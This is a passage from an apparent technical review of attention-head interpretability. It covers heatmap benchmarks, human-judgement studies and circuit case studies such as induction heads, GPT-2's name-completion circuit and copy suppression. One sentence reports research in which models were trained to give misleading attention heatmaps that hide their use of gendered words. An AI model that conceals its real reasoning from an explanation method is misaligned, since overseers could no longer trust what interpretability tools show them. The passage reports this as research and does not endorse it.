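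*UltraBERT-JEV* (2026) scores explanation methods against known evidence sentences. The learned attention coefficients of Cohen-Wang and colleagues reached an average precision of 0.33, compared with 0.41 for ContextCite, which ablates parts of the text, and 0.55 for a small add-on network that scores evidence. The test doesn't measure faithfulness, however, because another language model proposed the evidence sentences, and they support the correct answer even when the model under test chose a wrong one. A method that faithfully showed what led the model to a wrong answer would lose points.

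### What a planted clue leaves out

A single decisive token is about the easiest case for an explanation method, so failure is more informative than success. If attention misses the only informative words in a beer review, there is no reason to trust it to find a subtler shortcut in the same kind of model. Success on an easy clue guarantees little about harder ones. With the LSTM on long film reviews, gradient × input found single-token clues every time, but its score fell to 0.35 when the clue depended on a second token.

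Evidence in real text is also usually spread over more of the input. The tone of a review comes from many words, and there is no agreed list of the right ones to plant or recover. A heatmap can get a perfect score and still leave out what the model learned. If the order of two tokens determines the label, highlighting both tokens doesn't show that.

Planting a clue also produces a new model, so the results show how a method behaves on that architecture after that training, and they carry over to other models only by analogy. Zhou and colleagues suggest using the test as a dry run, in which researchers train a model that must use a known feature and check whether their planned method finds it before they analyse the real model. This seems sensible, and it takes little compute for a small classifier but much more for a large language model.

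### Asking people instead

The other common reference answer is human judgement. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) asked judges about a model's three highest-weighted words. As a control, they randomly shuffled the weights in half of the 200 samples for each task, and the judges didn't know which.

| | Film reviews, original weights | Film reviews, shuffled | bAbI questions, original weights | bAbI questions, shuffled |
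|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges found the top words relevant | 84% | 12% | 98.5% | 22% |
| Prediction was correct | 91% | 84% | 98% | 24% |

People liked the original heatmaps in both tasks, but for film reviews the model hardly needed the weights that produced them. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention reflects the model's reasoning when the input is a pair of texts, such as a passage and a question, but not when it is a single text. Their design exaggerates the contrast because, in their question-answering model, the question affects only the attention weights, and the classifier receives only the weighted average of the passage. Shuffling the weights cuts the classifier off from the question, so performance was bound to collapse. In a transformer, information from the question can also reach the classifier by other routes.

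*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* asked fifteen computer science graduates to choose between two attention heatmaps, one from an ordinary LSTM and one from a version trained to have more distinct hidden states. They judged 200 samples from each of four datasets, with three people judging each sample. They preferred the second model's heatmaps in 72% of Yelp reviews, 62% of SNLI pairs, 88% of paraphrase questions and 99% of bAbI questions. One visible reason is that punctuation received 28.6% of the ordinary model's attention on Yelp but only 3.1% of the second model's. On SNLI, however, the second model's heatmaps agreed slightly less with gradients than the ordinary model's did, even though people preferred them.

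Other researchers compare attention with data collected from people. Bibal and colleagues describe work by Sen and colleagues, who had people highlight the important words in a text and found that attention in bidirectional recurrent networks matched the highlights fairly well, especially on words annotators agreed about. Sood and colleagues used eye tracking and found that LSTMs and convolutional networks whose attention differed more from human reading also performed worse, but XLNet, a transformer, showed no such link.

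The match is weaker for current language models. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) had each method select as many words as the annotators had marked, then measured the overlap by F1, where 100 is a perfect match. These are the scores for Llama-3-8B after fine-tuning on each task.

| Method | Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | Fact checking (FEVER) | Medical biographies |
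|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 28.6 | 34.8 | 29.6 |
| Gradient size | 44.6 | 35.6 | 41.7 |
| Gradient × input | 49.2 | 36.3 | 46.7 |
| Random words | 26.5 | 33.9 | 22.0 |

Attention performed close to random on two of the three tasks. It did better in Mistral-7B, scoring 42.1 on the sentence pairs, but still trailed the gradient methods there.

### Why a good match can be wrong

These comparisons with people cannot show whether a heatmap is faithful, because a model may rely on something that no person would mark. In a beer review containing the phrase "one of the best I have ever had", people would mark "best" as evidence, not "the". But random labels had made "best" worthless, and the model was relying on articles, so a heatmap that matched people's marks perfectly would be plausible but wrong. Pruthi and colleagues produced misleading heatmaps deliberately by training models to hide their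 use of gendered words.

A poor match doesn't show that a heatmap is unfaithful either. Before fine-tuning, the open models in Fayyaz and colleagues' study did little better than guessing on the sentence pairs and the fact checking. A faithful explanation of a guess need not highlight the words that justify the right answer.

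## Case studies of individual heads

Some researchers have studied individual heads to find out what each one does with the words it attends to. Benchmarks don't show this, though they can show that a heatmap found a planted word or matched people's marks. The researchers usually guess what a head does from its attention pattern, then check the guess by examining what the head writes and by altering its input or output. These studies give the most detailed picture of what an attention pattern reveals and what it leaves out.

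### Induction heads

The head that completes "Aunt" with "Sally" is an induction head, the type researchers know best. It copies the word that followed the earlier "Aunt", and it relies on a previous-token head, whose heatmap shows only a diagonal stripe.

Elhage and colleagues worked this out from the weights of a two-layer model, which is much harder to do in a large one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that appears twice. Suppose the sequence contains "cup sky" and the model has just reached the second "cup". An induction head must meet two conditions:

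- **Prefix matching:** it attends to "sky", the token that followed "cup" the first time.
- **Copying:** its output raises the logit of "sky".

An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and it makes that token more likely to come next. Researchers test for both behaviors on repeated sequences of random tokens, so that the head can't rely on which words usually follow which. The attention pattern can show only the first behavior, because the second depends on the OV circuit. For a head that does both, a heatmap is about as useful as it ever is, since the token with the most weight is the one the head makes more likely.

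*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the outputs of induction heads to zero in three language models that were learning artificial token sequences from the prompt. As expected, all three did worse. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, so it had some other way of doing part of the task. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

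Olsson and colleagues also proposed, much more broadly, that induction heads are responsible for most of a model's ability to predict later tokens better than earlier ones. They describe their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models but only correlational for large models.

In large models, an induction head's match need not be literal. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic for viewing one head's behaviour across many texts. One of its examples is a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from the second token of "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". A heatmap shows this link but doesn't explain it. When the researchers broke the attention score down into features, they found one for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, paired with one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head matches the rhyme, then copies the line break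 as an ordinary induction head would copy a word.

### The name-completion circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The main measure, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

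"Interpretability in the Wild" started at the output and worked backwards. To test a head's direct effect, the paper replaced the head's output with what it produces when the sentence contains three unrelated names instead, and prevented the change from passing through any other head on its way to the logits. Patching three heads this way sharply reduced the logit difference, and patching two others increased it. The paper then repeated the procedure to find which heads had influenced those heads, and so on back to the words. It found 26 heads in seven groups. The table shows six of the groups, with the word where each is active and the word it mainly attends to.

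| Heads | Active at | Attend mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | final "to" | "Mary" | raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | final "to" | "Mary" | lower the logit of "Mary" |
| S-inhibition heads | final "to" | second "John" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | second "John" | first "John" | signal where the first "John" was |
| Induction heads | second "John" | "went" | signal where the first "John" was |
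| Previous-token heads | "went" | first "John" | let the induction heads find "went" |

The name movers and negative name movers in the first two rows have the same attention heatmap but opposite effects. Name movers give "Mary" an average weight of 0.59. To find out what the heads do with a name, Wang and colleagues took the vector at each name after the first feed-forward layer, passed it through a head's OV circuit, and checked whether that name was among the five highest logits. It was in more than 95% of cases for each name mover, and in fewer than 20% for an average head. When they flipped the sign of the OV circuit to test the negative name movers, the figure was 98%, against 12% for an average head. The test therefore separates the two groups almost perfectly.

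The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") put an average weight of 0.51 on the second "John", but they mostly carry the position of the *first* "John", which other heads had left at the second one. Wang and colleagues showed this by replacing the heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. When the altered sentences had different names in the same places, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When "Mary" and the first "John" had swapped places, it fell to −0.99, a preference for the wrong name. The heatmap correctly shows where the heads got their information, but almost anyone reading it would conclude that they carry the word "John" to the end of the sentence so that the name movers can avoid it.

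At the second "John", the induction heads attend to "went", as their definition predicts. Later heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John", though we would expect that output to promote "went" as the next word. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the later heads do this. They showed that the previous-token heads matter, though these look unremarkable. With every other head's output replaced by an average, the circuit reached a logit difference of 3.10, and removing the two previous-token heads from it reduced this to 1.31.

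Ablation can mislead as well, by making important heads look unimportant. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They call eight of these backup name movers. Four of the eight had attention patterns like a name mover's even before the removal, when they contributed little, so their heatmaps would have overstated their role.

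Wang and colleagues' circuit recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference. But when they searched for groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the effect they were explaining. They also don't know why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. Their explanation did predict a failure. Because the model relies on detecting the repeated name, an extra sentence that repeats the other name, such as "Mary had a good day", should cause errors. With one added, the model ranked "John" above the correct "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

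### A head that attends to a word to suppress it

One of the negative name movers, head 7 in layer 10, looked strange because it worked against the right answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied it on ordinary web text, of the kind GPT-2 learned from, and found a more general job:

1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
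2. The head attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

The head attends to the earlier "love" because the model has already given "love" a high score, and it then lowers that score. A large weight on "love" in a heatmap would usually be read the opposite way, as a sign that the earlier word is pushing the model to repeat it. Similarly, when GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John, the head attends to "Mary" because the name mover heads have already promoted "Mary".

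McDougall and colleagues checked what the head writes in two ways. Using only the weights, they passed each token in the vocabulary through the OV circuit, as if the head attended to that token alone. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten the head suppressed most. Most of the clearest exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". In real text, they collected every case where the head gave a source token more than 10% of its attention and measured how the vector taken from that token changed every logit. The source token was among the ten most suppressed in 78% of cases. When it was in the top ten but not first, the most suppressed token was usually closely related, such as "prison" when the source was "prisons".

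The second check matters most for the dispute over attention because it compares the attention weight with the head's effect on the output. For this head, a weight above 10% fairly reliably indicates that the head is suppressing the attended word. But we know that the head suppresses the word rather than promotes it only because someone examined the OV circuit.

To estimate how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression covers, the researchers kept only the head's contributions from the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. From each of these contributions, they kept only the part that lowered the token's own logit. This reduced head preserved 76.9% of the original head's effect on the model's output, measured by KL divergence. That is impressive for a single head over a broad range of text, but part of the 76.9% isn't specific to copy suppression,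 because the same reduction preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers. The share also fell to 45% when the researchers measured the absolute change in the model's error instead.

They had less success explaining where the head attends. In an idealised test, they gave the head a query that stood for the prediction of a single word, and for 95.7% of the vocabulary the same word got the highest score as a key. But on real text, when they recomputed the attention using only the part of the query that encodes such predictions, the head kept 25% of its effect. Allowing for related words and making other adjustments raised this to 61%. Something else in the query also affects where the head attends, and they aren't sure what it is.

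Copy suppression partly explains why removing the name movers did so little harm. Without them, earlier layers promote "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the model's recovery on this task to the two negative heads. The backup heads instead attend more to "Mary" when the name movers aren't copying it.

### Taking an attention score apart

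Why a head attends to a particular word remained the weakest part of these accounts. Kamath and colleagues addressed it with the method they used on the banana question, which they call QK attributions. It splits the score between reading position i and source position j into one term for each pair of features:

s_ij ≈ Σ_a Σ_b f_a g_b (u_a · W_QK w_b)

Here f_a and u_a are the strength and direction of feature a at position i, and g_b and w_b are the strength and direction of feature b at position j. Leftover terms cover the parts of the vectors that the features don't capture.

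A model has many heads, so the researchers also needed to know which ones to examine. For each link between a feature at one position and a feature at another in the next layer, they computed how much each head contributed:

contribution of head h = A_ij × f_s f_t (v_t · W_O W_V v_s)

A head's contribution to the connection between two features is its attention weight multiplied by the effect of its OV circuit. Suppose one head has a weight of 0.9 and an OV effect of 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.2 and an effect of 2. The first contributes 0.09 and the second 0.40, so the second is worth examining first, although it would be barely visible in a heatmap of attention weights. The researchers put features at every layer because the number of routes through heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them.

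They returned to the "Aunt Sally" text and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Using QK attributions, they found that the heads carrying "Sally" forward combined two rules of thumb, one favouring any name and one favouring the names of aunts and uncles. To test this, they took the heads that contributed most, about 3% to 10% of the model's heads, and turned down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally". They did this only in the computation of attention scores, so the content the heads could copy stayed the same. The model then offered generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

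This is stronger evidence than a list of large terms, because the answer disappeared when only the reason for attending to "Sally" had changed. The researchers had to change many heads, however, and they suspect this is because a later head compensates when one stops attending, as the backup name movers do. When they froze the patterns of the heads they weren't altering, they had to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same result.

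The researchers also studied how the model marks "Sally" as an aunt's name. The heads that carried this information looked like previous-token heads, but their attention scores came mostly from a "first name" feature at "Sally" paired with a "title before a name" feature at "Aunt". A heatmap of this example can't show whether a head attends to the previous token or to titles, because the title is the previous token. The analysis left out positional information, so position may still play a part.

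For the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the new analysis found that the relevant heads attend to tokens that carry a "correct answer" feature, and attend more strongly when the prompt calls for a choice between options. Weakening that feature on the tokens of option B and adding it to those of a wrong option changed the model's answer. It is still unclear how the model worked out that 1945 was correct, because the features miss parts of the vectors, which obscures the source of that information.

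QK attributions explain a head's scores but not its weights, which can change greatly with the scores of other words. Suppose a head gives "Sally" a score of 1 and ten other words −4 each. "Sally" then gets a weight of 0.94. If the other ten words also scored 1, "Sally" would get only 0.09, although the feature pairs behind its own score would be the same. Luger and colleagues add that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is there, otherwise to B" by giving A higher scores. A study of one pair of positions at a time can't detect such a rule.

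### Two reasons for the same weight

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* doesn't need a ready-made set of features. It collects query and key vectors from pairs of positions that match on some property and from pairs that don't, and subtracts one average from the other:

ΔC = average of q kᵀ over matching pairs − average of q kᵀ over non-matching pairs

If the pairs are alike in every other way, only the part of the score that depends on the property remains. The main directions of ΔC show where the queries and keys encode that property.

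One test on Llama 3.1-8B used prompts that list the contents of several boxes (the hat is in box O, the jam is in box Z) and then ask which box holds the jam. A head might attend to "Z" because "jam" was mentioned with it, or because the jam came second in the list and Z was the second box. Both would produce the same heatmap. The researchers found separate directions for order and for the identity of the item, usually two or three for order and nine or ten for identity. They then swapped the parts of two boxes' keys that lay along these directions. Swapping either set moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it, while swapping random directions did almost nothing.

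They also studied heads that pick out items of a requested category, such as fruits, from a list. Swapping the category directions moved much, but not all, of the attention from one item to another, so these heads respond to something else as well.

The method can measure how much of a score its directions leave unexplained, a useful safeguard that most accounts of heads lack. But researchers must know which property to test before they begin. In small trained heads with too few dimensions for all the properties they needed, the properties overlapped, and the method no longer recovered the right number of directions.

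### One head on many kinds of text

Most of these studies began with a task and looked for the heads that perform it. HeadVis starts from a head and shows the texts on which that head attends most strongly. Luger and colleagues used it to revisit heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had linked to a single task, and found that the task rarely accounted for everything the head did.

One early-layer head was known to measure the length of a line of text by attending from one line break to an earlier one. On ordinary text, it also does two unrelated things. The model splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. It also attends between the parts of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, so it seems to perform three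 different computations. The researchers could spot all three behaviours by reading examples of the head's attention patterns.

Even so, the patterns gave the wrong rule for one of the heads. Every year from 1000 to 1999 has the same two-part form, and both the examples and a breakdown of individual scores suggested that the head handles them all. But when the researchers tried the years one at a time in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They don't explain the cut-off. A few correct examples, each with a sensible explanation, were not enough to establish how the head behaves across the range.

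A second head selects the answer in multiple-choice questions, but its role is broader. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seems to copy whatever the model has already marked as relevant, whether that is the right option, the sentiment label in a prompt or the next speaker in a dialogue. Its activations formed a single cloud with no clusters. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single general behaviour, but they have no description precise enough to test against every example.

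The third head attends between places, and its pattern was the hardest to read. In sentences such as "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", where one of the five cities was foreign, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own in 98% of 185 cases. The head's query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, produce this result. Before they are applied, the vectors for a country and its own cities point in similar directions (an average cosine of 0.17, where 1 means the same direction). Afterwards, a country's query points away from the keys of its own cities (−0.47) and is unrelated to those of other cities (0.01).

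This helped explain why, in a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The weight fell to 0.08 when the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and to 0.10 when they replaced it with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital. They found that an earlier head attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit mentioned earlier in the text, and wrote Zambian features at "a". The later head was responding to those features rather than to the word "a" itself.

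The heatmap alone would not have revealed this. It is another clear case of the mixed-positions problem, since by the middle layers the vector at "a" carried information about Zambia, but the heatmap still labelled it "a". A mismatch with Zambia doesn't fully account for the weight of 0.87, though. When the researchers tried the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27, well above Zambia's but far below Ivory Coast's. Their test also changed the country rather than the stored feature. Removing the Zambian features at "a" while leaving "Ivory Coast" in place would test the explanation more directly.

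### How typical are these heads?

Researchers choose heads that have a large effect on a task, that stand out on some measure, or that they can make sense of. Luger and colleagues say they picked the line-length head because its behaviours separated so cleanly. A head chosen at random is probably much less likely to be as easy to interpret.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to avoid this problem by inspecting all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a layer's output from a small number of active features, and read through the ten features most closely tied to each head. They estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. The estimate depends on human judgement of which roles are unrelated, and that can be hard to judge. The answer-selection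 head's uses, for example, looked different until someone compared them closely. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a head with one main job, like the copy-suppression head, is unusual, and what a large weight means usually depends on which role the head is performing on that text.

Some behaviours may not belong to any single head. Jermyn and colleagues found signs that models spread attention features across layers as well as across the heads within a layer. In an 18-layer model, features learned jointly from the heads of layers 4 and 10 described both layers with roughly half as many active features as two sets learned separately. Examining one head at a time would reveal only a fragment of such a feature. Luger and colleagues expect that some behaviours make sense only when several heads are viewed together, but say they have no confirmed example from a real language model.

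The choice of prompts limits the conclusions as much as the choice of heads does. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, and on those sentences head 7 in layer 10 seemed to suppress names. On web text, it suppressed copied words of almost any kind. When they altered their own sentences to mention "Mary" twice, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their circuit didn't cover. The circuit may also be particular to GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, a few heads again had most of the direct effect on the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names. Copy suppression seems to carry over better. Using a test of the QK circuit, McDougall and colleagues picked out two of the three heads in GPT-2 medium that worked most strongly against the right name, although they don't have a detailed account of how those heads work.

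Automation could reduce the bias in choosing heads. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) argues that the main directions of a head's QK matrix line up with the features the head responds to, and examines this in a toy model whose features are known. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) applies a related idea to every head in Llama 3.2-1B. It takes the three strongest directions in each head's queries, keys and values and has an automatic system describe the texts that activate them. This paper too finds heads with several interpretations. It also notes that such systems can produce plausible descriptions even of random directions. Researchers therefore need to test a description by using it to predict attention on new text and checking the result, the kind of test that the "years 1000 to 1999" description failed.
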